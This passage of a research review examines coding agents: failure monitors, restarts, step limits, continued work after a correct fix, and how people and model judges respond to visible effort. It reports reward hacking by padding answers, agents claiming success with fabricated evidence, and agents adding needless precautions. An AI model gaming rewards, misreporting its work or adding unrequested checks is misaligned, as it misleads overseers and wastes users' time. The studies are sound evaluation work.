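Jain and Vedam also restarted runs on 19 tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library, at a fixed point (after 16 of 30 calls) instead of using a monitor. The success rate appeared to rise by 2.29 points for one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. For a second model, it fell by 42.29 points. They then checked 103 combinations of task and decision time, and none had enough data to show whether continuing or restarting was better. The tasks are too few to support firm conclusions,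 but the second model's results show that a badly timed restart can greatly reduce the success rate.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts on a much larger scale by replaying their recorded runs. A policy either let a run continue or stopped it at 20,000 tokens and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts had to fit within one cap. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, these were the results for Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent when the policy stopped about half the runs:

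| Policy | Tasks resolved | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Let every run continue | 28.7% | 68,100 |
| Restart the runs that a predictor scored worst | 20.7% | 69,930 |
| Restart the same share at random | 18.7% | not reported |

The predictor beat random restarts by 1.98 points even though it couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute about 1.75 points of that gain to which tasks the policy restarted and about 0.24 to which attempts it picked within a task. The predictor stopped more runs on hard tasks, where continuing would rarely have succeeded, so it discarded fewer successes than random restarts did. Letting runs continue still resolved far more tasks than restarting them, and it cost less.

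Letting runs continue was better than restarting them in 216 of 224 settings. Seven of the others were ties, and in the last, restarting resolved 0.003 points more at a higher cost. This is weaker evidence for continuing than the count suggests, because half the settings restart runs at random instead of using a predictor. Caps of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens also favour continuing, because they leave the new attempt only 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, and at least 91% of runs need more than that. Only 56 settings, with caps of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens, test a predictor and leave a reasonable budget for the new attempt. Continuing was better in at least 55 of them.

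Counting each token once also makes restarts look more expensive than they are. The cost of rereading a log grows roughly with the square of its length. For one log of 75,000 tokens, that cost is proportional to 75² = 5,625, while for two logs of 20,000 and 55,000 tokens it is proportional to 20² + 55² = 3,425, or 39% less. A cap set in money would therefore let the new attempt run longer, which might narrow the eight-point gap but is unlikely to reverse it.

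### Restarts that keep the edits

Wang and colleagues gave each new attempt a full budget, which removes the handicap in Srinivasan and colleagues' replay. They compared two kinds of restart after the same alarms. In a cold restart, the agent keeps nothing from the stopped run. In the other, it starts with a clean history but can inspect, apply or ignore the stopped run's edits. The scaffold labels those edits unverified and leaves them unapplied until the agent requests them.

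For Qwen3.6-27B, they used a threshold meant to stop up to 25% of successful runs. Their percentages imply that it stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 80 would have succeeded and 114 failed:

| After the alarm | Resolved among the 80 | Resolved among the 114 | Resolved among all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and continue | 80 | 0 | 333 (66.6%) |
| Cold restart | 58 | 23 | 334 (66.8%) |
| Restart with the old edits available | 73 | 33 | 359 (71.8%) |

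The cold restarts are an independent check on the critics' argument. Each new attempt has the same model, task and number of steps as the old one. If the monitor had picked out attempts that were going unusually badly, the new ones should have succeeded more often. They succeeded 81 times, while the stopped runs would have succeeded 80 times. We would expect this result if the monitor recognises hard tasks but not bad attempts.

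Some ability to spot bad attempts may still exist. Cold restarts changed the outcome of 45 runs, so chance alone could easily shift the number resolved by six or seven either way. Wang and colleagues tested cold restarts with three models at two thresholds each, and the resolution rate rose by 0.2 to 2.6 points in all six tests. These results aren't independent, but they point to a small real signal.

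Keeping the edits clearly helped Qwen3.6-27B, which resolved 25 more tasks than it did with cold restarts. Fifteen of those were in runs that the monitor should not have stopped. Many of these runs may already have contained a working patch, since Cim and colleagues found that agents often continue for a long time after writing one. The other ten were in runs that would have failed, where a fresh look at the old edits may have helped the agent see what was wrong.

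The gain of 5.2 points was the largest of the six that Wang and colleagues report for this method. The others ranged from 3.0 to 4.0 points, and for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B the advantage over cold restarts was only 1.2 to 2.2 points. The restarts also used more tokens than running each task once. For Qwen3.6-27B at this threshold, total use rose by 43.8% with the old edits and 18.2% without them.

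The experiment didn't restart randomly chosen runs with their edits available, which would have been an important control. Restarting with an unfinished patch might help regardless of which runs the monitor picked. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on predicting failure.

Another option is to interrupt a run with advice, but the effect depends on the agent. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 to comment on the agent's mistakes as it works. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's resolution rate by 4.2 points and lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2. Advice from a stronger model probably helps a weak agent more often than it distracts the agent, while a capable agent loses more from being interrupted.

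### Saving money without spotting bad attempts

A monitor that can only recognise which tasks are hard can still reduce costs. In the example with two Django tasks, stopping every run of the hard task would end half the runs and lose one success in ten. That might be acceptable to anyone who pays for thousands of runs and doesn't need every task solved. The token savings that Wang and colleagues measured hold regardless of what the monitor has learned.

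Srinivasan and colleagues object that if a monitor detects only difficulty, we could skip the hard tasks before starting and save the first 20,000 tokens. How well this would work depends on how well we can predict difficulty from the task description. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified from the description alone, and 0.841 with further information about the task. Their scheduler shows how useful knowing a task's difficulty can be. With a limit of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 tasks when the scheduler chose the order and 53 when the model took the tasks in turn.

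Watching the agent work adds some information beyond the task description, though it may mostly be further evidence that the task is hard. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, simple features of the description had a pooled AUROC of 0.57 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, and adding the first 20,000 tokens of the run raised it to 0.61. At the 5% target, Wang and colleagues' monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures with the recent steps and 22.8% without them.

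The right response to an alarm depends on why the agent is likely to fail. If the task is too hard for the agent, another attempt will probably fail too, so a person or a stronger model should take over. Trying again makes sense if only the current attempt has gone wrong. In repeated runs by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to task difficulty and 42% to differences between attempts by the same model at the same task. New attempts could therefore fix many failures, but current monitors can't reliably identify which ones.

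### How independent is the evidence?

The three critical studies come from one group and share an author, Wesley Assunção of North Carolina State University, who also worked with Mehtiyev on the comparison of 19 agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues analysed the same 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, so their results near 0.50 for that agent are largely one finding. Srinivasan and colleagues also analysed 79,928 separate runs, where the within-task scores were just as low at 20,000 tokens.

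Evidence from outside the group is mostly consistent with this. The blog analysis of CoderForge used different runs by the same agent. It paired failed and successful attempts at the same task, and no early warning sign it measured ranked the failed attempt higher in more than about 57% of pairs. Cold restarts by Wang and colleagues suggest that their monitor adds little information beyond task difficulty. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite work by Yigit Utku Bulut on mathematical reasoning, in which early predictions barely separated attempts at the same problem and continuing worked better than restarting.

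Only Jain and Vedam have independently tested something like restarting with the old edits. After certain errors, they discarded the agent's conversation but kept its changed files and gave it a summary of the files' state. This didn't improve results, but the test covered only a few SymPy tasks. Their agent also had to work from the changed files, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent could ignore them.

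No outside group has repeated Fail-Fast as Wang and colleagues designed it. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a similar monitor on same-task pairs and got a within-task AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, on 32,406 runs, but they left out the test-progress labels and made a single prediction at 20,000 tokens instead of monitoring the rest of the run. Wang and colleagues report only results pooled across tasks, though their 11 runs per task are enough to calculate how often their monitor ranks a failed attempt above a successful one on the same task at each step after the twentieth.

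## Do agents succeed more often when allowed more steps?

Researchers can test whether extra steps help or harm by giving the same agent the same tasks under different step limits and comparing how many it resolves. Comparing finished runs can't show this, because agents use the extra steps mostly on hard tasks, so failed runs could be longer on average even if every agent did better with a higher limit.

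Some of these experiments can't detect harm from a higher step limit because the agent doesn't know its limit and the scaffold discards unfinished work. Runs that end before the original limit are unaffected, and runs that reach it already count as failures, so raising the limit can lower the success rate only by chance. An experiment can detect harm only if the agent knows its budget and works differently because of it, or if researchers test the unfinished patch.

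### Limits on turns

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran the open-source scaffold TRAE Agent on 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. They let three models work without a turn limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the turns each model had used. In the limited runs, the scaffold gave the agent the number of turns remaining after each turn. The table shows tasks resolved out of 100, with the approximate limit in brackets.

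| Model | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 (44 turns) | 63 (52) | 71 (64) | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 (19 turns) | 52 (29) | 65 (45) | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 (39 turns) | 57 (50) | 57 (66) | 62 |

More turns clearly help when the limit is tight. Raising the limit beyond the 75th percentile brings only small gains and costs much more. Compared with unlimited runs, a limit at that percentile cut spending by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for Gemini. Gao and Peng suggest that mild pressure made Gemini work better, but it solved only two more tasks with the limit than without one. They also describe a SymPy task that Gemini solved in 35 turns with a limit and failed in 82 turns without one, but two attempts under identical conditions can differ just as much.

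Gao and Peng also calculated how many tasks the agents would have resolved if the scaffold had cut off the unlimited runs without warning. With a cutoff at the 75th percentile of run length, the totals fall to 63 for Claude and 54 for each of the others. Of the roughly 25 longest runs per model, Claude had succeeded in 12, Gemini in 9 and GPT-4.1 in 8. Those success rates are well below the 71–84% for shorter runs, but the cutoff would still lose 8 to 12 solved tasks per hundred.

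Agents that knew the limit lost much less. At the tightest limit, Claude resolved 60 tasks, compared with 24 in the calculation for an unannounced cutoff. Much of the difference could come from Claude skipping its last checks and submitting sooner, rather than finding fixes faster, because the calculation counts a run as failed if the agent hadn't submitted by the limit, even if its patch was already correct. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes the same problem with a limit of 120 commands. Agents that didn't see how many commands they had used tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing.

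In another test, Gao and Peng gave agents a low turn limit and extended it once if they ran out. Compared with a fixed limit at the same maximum, the number of resolved tasks differed by at most three, and costs fell by 6–24%. They explain that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks. This explanation holds only if agents do more work when they know they have more turns, because a high limit adds no cost when an agent finishes early.

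For some agents, extra steps eventually stop helping. *AgentStop* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B in mini-swe-agent, where it resolved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Every run that continued past step 60 failed, and many of these runs reached the step limit. Claude 4 Sonnet, by contrast, succeeded in nearly half of its runs that lasted more than 64 turns.

The best limit may also depend on the repository. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 runs across six repositories. In Matplotlib, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20. In Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31. A limit of 40 turns would stop a typical Matplotlib failure but not a typical Sphinx one. These averages are rough, since only ten of the 60 runs failed.

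### How long agents continue after the fix

A limit on turns affects when an agent must submit, but the agent may have had a correct patch long before then. Cim and colleagues measured this delay by placing a program between the agent and the model that saved the current patch after every step. After the run, they ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct patch in an isolated copy of the repository. The agent never saw the results, so they couldn't influence its behaviour.

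If F is the first step at which the patch passes and S is the last step of the run, the termination lag is S − F, and its share of the run is (S − F)/S. An agent that has the fix at step 10 and submits at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps, or 80% of the run. These are medians for OpenHands:

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (step) | Steps after it | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
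| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The two newest models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, reached a correct patch much sooner, but they still spent a third to a half of a typical successful run taking further steps after that. The scaffold made little difference for Qwen3-Coder, whose share was 37% in mini-swe-agent.

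Stopping every successful run at its first correct patch would lose no resolved tasks and would shorten a typical successful run by the share in the last column. It would save less over all runs, because most failed runs never contain a correct patch. Qwen3-Coder resolved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, and its median run lasted 53 steps. If the medians are treated as averages, stopping early would save about 0.438 × 16 = 7 steps per task, or 13%. It would save a larger share of tokens, because the agent rereads its history at each step and that history is longest at the end. Between the first correct patch and the end of the run, the text the model read at each step grew by 30% for Qwen3-Coder and 78% for Laguna-XS.2.

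Removing steps can cut costs. *TurnCost* (2026) attributes 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost to the number of turns and 4% to the size of the tool outputs. But it does not show whether agents can skip turns without resolving fewer tasks. The savings that Cim and colleagues calculated from stopping runs early are an upper limit, because identifying the exact step at which to stop requires the hidden tests.

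In practice, an agent could follow the rule of submitting after its first edit to the source code. Among runs that ever reached a correct patch, the first edit was correct in 82% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, 48% for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual and 38% for Seed-OSS-36B on SWE-bench Pro. The rule would therefore lower Qwen3-Coder's resolution rate from 43.8% to about 36%, and Laguna-XS.2's from 48% to about 25%. Continuing after the first edit helps, especially on harder tasks, although most steps after the first *correct* edit look unnecessary in hindsight.

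After the first correct patch, agents spent 48–63% of their remaining steps on checks (running tests, writing test scripts and building the project) and 15–29% on further exploration. Only 2–6% of these steps were new edits to the source code, except for Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro (19%). For Qwen3-Coder on Verified, that is roughly ten checking steps and less than one edit in a typical successful run.

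Some of this work, such as tidying the code or covering another case, may improve the patch in ways the benchmark doesn't measure, since maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

### Correct fixes lost to later edits

Later edits can also break a working patch. Of the runs in which Cim and colleagues found a correct patch at some point, 1% ended with an incorrect one for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, 4% for GPT-6 Luna and 8% for both open models on Multilingual. More often, the agent broke a correct patch and then repaired it, which happened in another 3–31% of runs.

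Stopping at the first correct patch would raise resolution rates by about 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder on Verified and 4 points for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual. Between about 1% and 8% of these two models' failed runs had contained a correct patch at some point.

*Coherence Collapse* describes one such run. In the task django-15277, the official fix adds a check on a text field's length only if the field has a maximum length. Qwen3-32B wrote exactly this fix at turn 34. Fourteen steps later it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a line that set another property of the field. This broke the field, and the final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

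Confirmed cases like this are rare in that study. Among 914 SWE-agent failures in which the agent edited the right code, 97 contained an earlier edit that closely resembled the official fix. The five that matched it exactly all passed the hidden tests. Another 25 were near matches, but the researchers couldn't test them reliably. The study's headline figure of 39.7% is much higher because it also counts, without evidence that they ever contained a working fix, 266 runs in which the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived.

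Five is also a minimum, because a correct patch can differ from the official one. Cim and colleagues tested every patch, so they would catch such cases. That may be why their rates are higher, though they also used different models.

In *Coherence Collapse*, repeated editing accounted for 10.5% of the shortest quarter of these failures and 52.9% of the longest. Losing a near-correct edit accounted for 10–11% of every quarter. The paper concludes that longer runs don't make this loss more likely, but its data include only failures, and the chance of losing a good edit also depends on how many successful runs of each length kept one.

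The paper proposes saving any edit that passes the tests, which would have rescued all five confirmed cases. But the researchers used the benchmark's hidden tests, and a working agent would have only the repository's existing tests and any it writes itself. Running tests after every edit could also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

### Reasoning effort and overthinking

An agent can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before each action. Li and colleagues varied the reasoning-effort setting of commercial agents on 277 SWE-bench tasks, with three runs per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

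| Agent and model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Cost at low effort, relative to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 65.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 | −45.5% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 | −31.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 | −33.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | −43.9% |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 5 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 75.0 | −41.9% |

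Raising effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the resolution rate in every case, by 3.6 to 10.3 percentage points. Rates varied by less than two points between repeats, so chance is unlikely to explain the increases. Low effort was still cheaper per resolved task, by about 37% for Sonnet 5 in Claude Code.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because a higher setting can lengthen both the reasoning and the run, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 in Badertdinov and Golubev's data. The gains could come from better decisions at each step, more steps, or both.

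*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because it uses "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be acting and reading the results, rather than working for too long. An overthinking agent may plan without carrying out its plans, issue several dependent commands without waiting for output, or cut its run short because it has only imagined that its fix works.

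Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score about 3,900 OpenHands runs for overthinking, from 0 to 10, without seeing the outcomes. Models with higher average scores resolved fewer tasks. Each extra point was associated with a resolve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among other models. But smaller models tended to have higher scores, so low ability could explain both the overthinking and the failures.

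Their comparison of OpenAI's o1 at two reasoning-effort settings avoids that problem. At high effort, o1 resolved 29.1% of tasks, compared with 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was lower (2.43 versus 2.77). The extra reasoning seems to have helped the model act sensibly.

The score may still help choose between attempts. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower score, the model resolved 27.3% of tasks. This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because both attempts used the same model on the same task. The two runs cost $800, compared with $1,400 for one high-effort run, although the $800 appears to exclude the cost of the judge.

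Li and colleagues found that more reasoning effort helps later models, as it helped o1, at least up to the "high" setting. They didn't score overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues defined it, so their results can't show whether newer agents still reason when they should act.

### Four uses of extra steps

An agent can use extra steps to find a fix, check it, repeat work after finding it, or undo it. Each leaves different evidence:

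| Use | How common it is | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fix | In 18–62% of runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit wasn't enough | Hidden tests on the patch after each step |
| Checking the fix | 48–63% of steps after the first correct patch | The type of command, and proof that the patch was already correct |
| Repeating work | Not measured separately from checking | Whether the agent repeats a check without changing the code |
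| Undoing the fix | 1–8% of runs that reached a correct patch | Hidden tests on the earlier and final patches |

An agent may spend all of a 50-step run searching, or fix the bug at step 10 and spend 40 steps checking, or fix it at step 10 and break the fix at step 30. The number of steps can't distinguish these cases. The log also records when the agent first edited the source code, which separates the initial search from later work. After that edit, an agent checking a correct patch can look exactly like one checking a wrong patch.

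Repeated errors don't reliably predict failure either. Of the 60 runs that Li and colleagues profiled, 45 produced the same error message more than once, including 36 of the 50 successful runs. More than half of the money spent after the first repeated error went to runs that eventually succeeded.

The value of extra steps may depend on what the agent learns from them. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers corrected a false claim in each agent's reasoning when it was about to submit. The agents then worked for a median of 17 more steps, and 89.0% of the revised patches contained the fix for the corresponding defect. Test results improved in only 33 of about 180 replays, partly because many patches had other defects. The agents had already decided to stop before the correction, so a higher step limit alone would not have led them to make these repairs.

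## Do people and model judges take visible effort for quality?

A developer reviewing a coding agent's patch usually has no hidden tests to run, but can often read the log, including the agent's comments on its own progress. When people can't easily judge a result, they sometimes judge it by how much work seems to have gone into it. This tendency depends on what they think effort means, and it reverses when the result is plainly bad. There is less evidence on coding agents, and most of it suggests the opposite, with developers giving lower ratings to runs that contain unnecessary work. But none of it comes from showing raters the same patch with a short log and with a long one.

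### Poems, paintings and armour

Judging quality by apparent effort is called the effort heuristic, after a 2004 paper by Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues. They asked people to rate a poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and thought it was worth more money. In another experiment, participants compared two paintings by the same artist. Half heard that the first took 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. They tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

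A third experiment is closer to code review because it varied how clearly people could see what they were judging. Participants rated medieval armour from images after being told that the smith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on it. The stated hours affected ratings more when the image was blurry than when it was sharp. A reviewer reading a large patch in unfamiliar code may be in a similar position to the participants who saw the blurry image.

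FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat these results, by Ziano and colleagues (2023). They reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised poem experiment with a different pool of participants was inconclusive. They didn't repeat the armour experiment, so the catalogue has no independent check of the result most relevant to code review.

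Whether people infer quality from effort also depends on which belief they have in mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from long hours. In a second version, changing only whether participants judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first also changed the inference.

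Apparent effort can even lower ratings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, asked undergraduates to rate 20 drawings that were examples of everyday creativity rather than professional art. Across three experiments, the students gave lower ratings to drawings described as taking more effort.

A reviewer could reasonably believe that difficult bugs take a lot of digging, or that a competent engineer finds the cause quickly. By Cho and Schwarz's account, two reviewers who differ on this could read the same 60-step log and draw opposite conclusions. A rating form that asks about the agent's thoroughness might encourage the first belief, and one that asks about its skill might encourage the second.

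### Watching a website work

In the effort heuristic experiments, researchers told people how long something took. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) let people watch the work instead. They built imitation travel and dating websites that showed either a running display of the search or only a progress bar, then returned the same result. They call the extra value people place on a service when they can see it apparently working the labor illusion.

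Participants rated the service on a seven-point scale of perceived value, which averaged questions about quality, price and whether they would use it.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: flights, 266 people | Visible search or progress bar, with waits of 10–60 seconds | 5.36 with the search visible, 4.96 with the bar |
| 2: flights, 118 people | A site with a wait, or one with instant results | 62–63% chose the wait when the search was visible; 42% (30 seconds) and 23% (60 seconds) with the bar |
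| 3: flights, 143 people | 30-second wait with a visible search, a list of sites shown beforehand, or only the bar | 5.13, 4.49 and 3.82 |
| 4: flights, 116 people | Visible search or bar, covering 3 or 36 sites | 3 sites: 4.65 and 4.44; 36 sites: 5.16 and 4.47 |
| 5: dating, 280 people | 15-second visible search or an instant result | Attractive match: 4.06 and 3.34; unattractive match: 2.47 and 3.24 |

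People valued seeing the search, but not the wait. In the first experiment, ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, whether or not participants could see the search. In the third, the visible search scored 1.31 points above a wait with only a progress bar, but just 0.37 above an instant result with no list, which scored 4.76. Much of the visible search's benefit was to offset the annoyance of waiting, which a developer who leaves an agent running and reads the log later doesn't feel.

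It is less clear whether more visible work earns more credit. In the fourth experiment, participants noticed that a search of 36 sites covered more than a search of three, but their ratings of the service didn't differ significantly. Buell and Norton conclude that showing the work matters more than how much work there is. But the benefit of a visible search was 0.69 points with 36 sites and 0.21 with three, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out a real effect of quantity, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would give a 60-step log more credit than a 20-step one.

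In the fifth experiment, visible effort seemed to make a poor result look worse. All participants received a supposedly ideal match with the same compatibility score, and the researchers varied only the photograph. When the photograph was unattractive, people who had watched the site search rated it lower than people who got the match at once. After a 30-second visible search, the rating fell further, to 2.10.

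If this carries over to coding agents, a long log would count against a patch that visibly breaks the program, but it might still count in favour of one that passes every test the developer can run and has a hidden fault. In the benchmark data, agents often submit plausible patches of this second kind, which fail only the hidden tests.

In real workplaces, letting customers see the work can also change how it is done. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* includes field experiments in food service where customers and kitchen staff could see each other. It reports a 22.2% rise in customer-reported quality, but orders also moved through the kitchen 19.2% faster, so some of the higher ratings may reflect better service and not just the sight of people working.

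### Waiting for a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots, which are closer to coding agents, also suggest that people interpret time as effort. *Watching AI Think* (2026) studied chatbots that display their thinking before they reply. Participants described the thinking time as effort, and those using a chatbot designed to seem expert described greater trust in its suggestions.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants received answers from a single model after different delays and interpreted slower answers as a sign of deliberation. In *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ, so a delay may improve ratings only up to a point.

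Chen and colleagues also analysed blind votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it, or showed a stored one almost instantly. The researchers found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes (those that were not ties) when it appeared gradually, but 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

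Visible effort may explain this, but text may also be easier to follow when it appears gradually, and the votes are consistent with both explanations. Once text was appearing gradually, extra time didn't help. Waits varied across 324,029 conversations, partly because the companies serving the models were busier on some days than on others. Chen and colleagues used this variation to rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling also made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question.

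People can also take slowness as a sign of poor work. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate. They saw slowness as effort, but they thought prediction should be easy for a machine, so they didn't take the effort as a sign of quality. A developer who considers a bug trivial might react to a slow coding agent the same way.

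### Length bias in reward models

Longer answers can also win votes because they look like more work, or because they contain more useful information. The first possibility matters for training because chatbot developers commonly use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn choices into scores. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

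Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one twice as long as the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. To reproduce those choices, the reward model must score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. If each further doubling has the same effect, an answer four times as long scores 0.81 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 69% chance of being chosen over the shortest one. The chatbot can then raise its score by padding its answers.

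*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that, in models of the time, longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward during training. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the benefit of the full procedure.

Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and votes can't measure the bias. One solution is to pad an answer with text that adds no information and see whether it wins more often. Another is to add a length-difference term to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimate it from many votes, and calculate the win rate with the difference set to zero. If a model's answers are always twice as long as its rival's and win 60% of the time, a length effect of 0.41 per doubling would account for the whole advantage, and the adjusted win rate would be 50%.

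Researchers can't estimate that length effect from these two models alone. If one model's answers are always twice as long, they can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, just as they can't separate the effect of a long run from that of a hard task when each task appears only once. Even with a good estimate, correcting for length can unfairly penalise a model whose answers are longer because they cover more. Developers who trust the estimate can subtract the length term from the reward, or balance the training data so that the preferred answer is not usually the longer one.

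The same methods work when the judge is a model instead of a person. But they measure a preference for long answers, whereas much of a coding agent's log is program output, and a judge who sees only the patch never reads the log. The 2023 results are a good reason to test current judges for length bias, but they don't show how large that bias is today or whether it extends to the number of steps in a run.

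### What users' ratings of coding agents measure

Findings about how people judge poems, travel sites and chatbots may not apply to coding agents. Ratings from people who used a coding agent are more direct evidence. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) analysed 1,747 rated sessions with a software agent. Satisfaction was slightly higher when the session included committing the work (a correlation of 0.101) or pushing it to a shared repository (0.117). Each accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

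These correlations don't show how well ratings agree with tests. A user may ask a question that needs no code, or save the agent's work by hand after a successful session. The sample is also selective. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who gave ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't.

The researchers read 20 of the low-rated sessions closely and found that negative sentiment and large numbers of user messages often followed concrete failures by the agent. In those sessions, a long exchange was a sign of trouble, and users didn't reward it as diligence. However, the number of user messages doesn't show how many steps the agent took, since an agent can take 80 steps after a single message.

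Even a clear negative correlation between length and ratings wouldn't prove that users aren't swayed by visible effort, because long runs may also fail more often. Suppose users give 4 points to a working patch and 2 to a broken one, then add half a point if the log is long. If 80 of 100 short runs work, the short runs average 3.6 points. If only 40 of 100 long runs work, the long runs average 2.8 before the bonus and 3.3 after it, which is still below the short runs even though every user favoured length.

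### When developers dislike extra work

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has stronger evidence about unnecessary work, because the two tasks in each of its 200 pairs differ by a single fact. It tests whether coding agents take precautions that the situation doesn't require. In one version of a task, for example, the repository may show that an automated system already runs the full test suite on every change, so repeating those checks is unnecessary. In the other version, that fact is missing or reversed, and the same checks may be sensible.

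The researchers ran eight models in Claude Code and Codex, for 9,600 runs in total. Agents took precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of the runs where the evidence showed they weren't needed, depending on the model and scaffold. The rate rose by up to 68.7 percentage points when instructions didn't specify how much checking was enough.

When twenty developers rated runs, unnecessary precautions lowered their satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. This is the most direct evidence that developers don't simply reward an agent for doing more. But it doesn't isolate the effect of run length, because unnecessary precautions include backups and extra protective code as well as repeated tests. The developers may have objected mainly to a cluttered patch.

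The paired tasks also show why effort is hard to judge from a log. A reviewer who knows about the automated tests will see repeated checks as a waste of time, but one who doesn't may see them as careful work.

Luo and colleagues cite similar evidence from other studies. In one, developers said they disliked trajectories with excessive edits and changes they hadn't requested. In another, overengineering was a leading reason for reverting code written by agents. Both findings concern the size of the change more than the time it took, so they don't show how developers would react to a long search that ended in a one-line fix.

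### What model judges are told to reward

Researchers often use a model to score sessions because few users leave ratings. The model's instructions can determine how effort affects the score. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations between developers and coding agents, gives its judge the full transcript and asks whether the agent made steady progress (or "did it spin") and whether the user had to fight the agent.

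*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a judge that scores sessions from 0 to 100. The prompt tells the judge to give more weight to test output, code changes and the final state of the repository than to unsupported claims in the conversation. It also tells the judge to consider whether the agent took unnecessary detours or repeated failed approaches.

These prompts are meant to stop judges from believing an agent that merely claims success and from treating repetition as persistence. The first error is a real risk, since some of the failing agents that Zhao and colleagues studied claimed success with fabricated evidence. But the prompts don't show that judges complied, or that confident narration had no effect on their scores. And a judge that marks down repetition may only be following instructions, so its scores are poor evidence of how it would treat repetition without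 them.

The prompts also combine success and efficiency in a single score, so a low score can mean either a failed run or a slow success. For example, an agent that fixes a difficult bug after 60 steps may lose points for its detours, while one that fixes an easy bug in 10 steps loses none.

*SWE-chat* treats thanks and other signs of user satisfaction as evidence of success. This is sensible when the user has checked the result, but if the user was only impressed by how hard the agent seemed to work, the judge's score will reflect the same mistake.

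### Judging the log or only the patch

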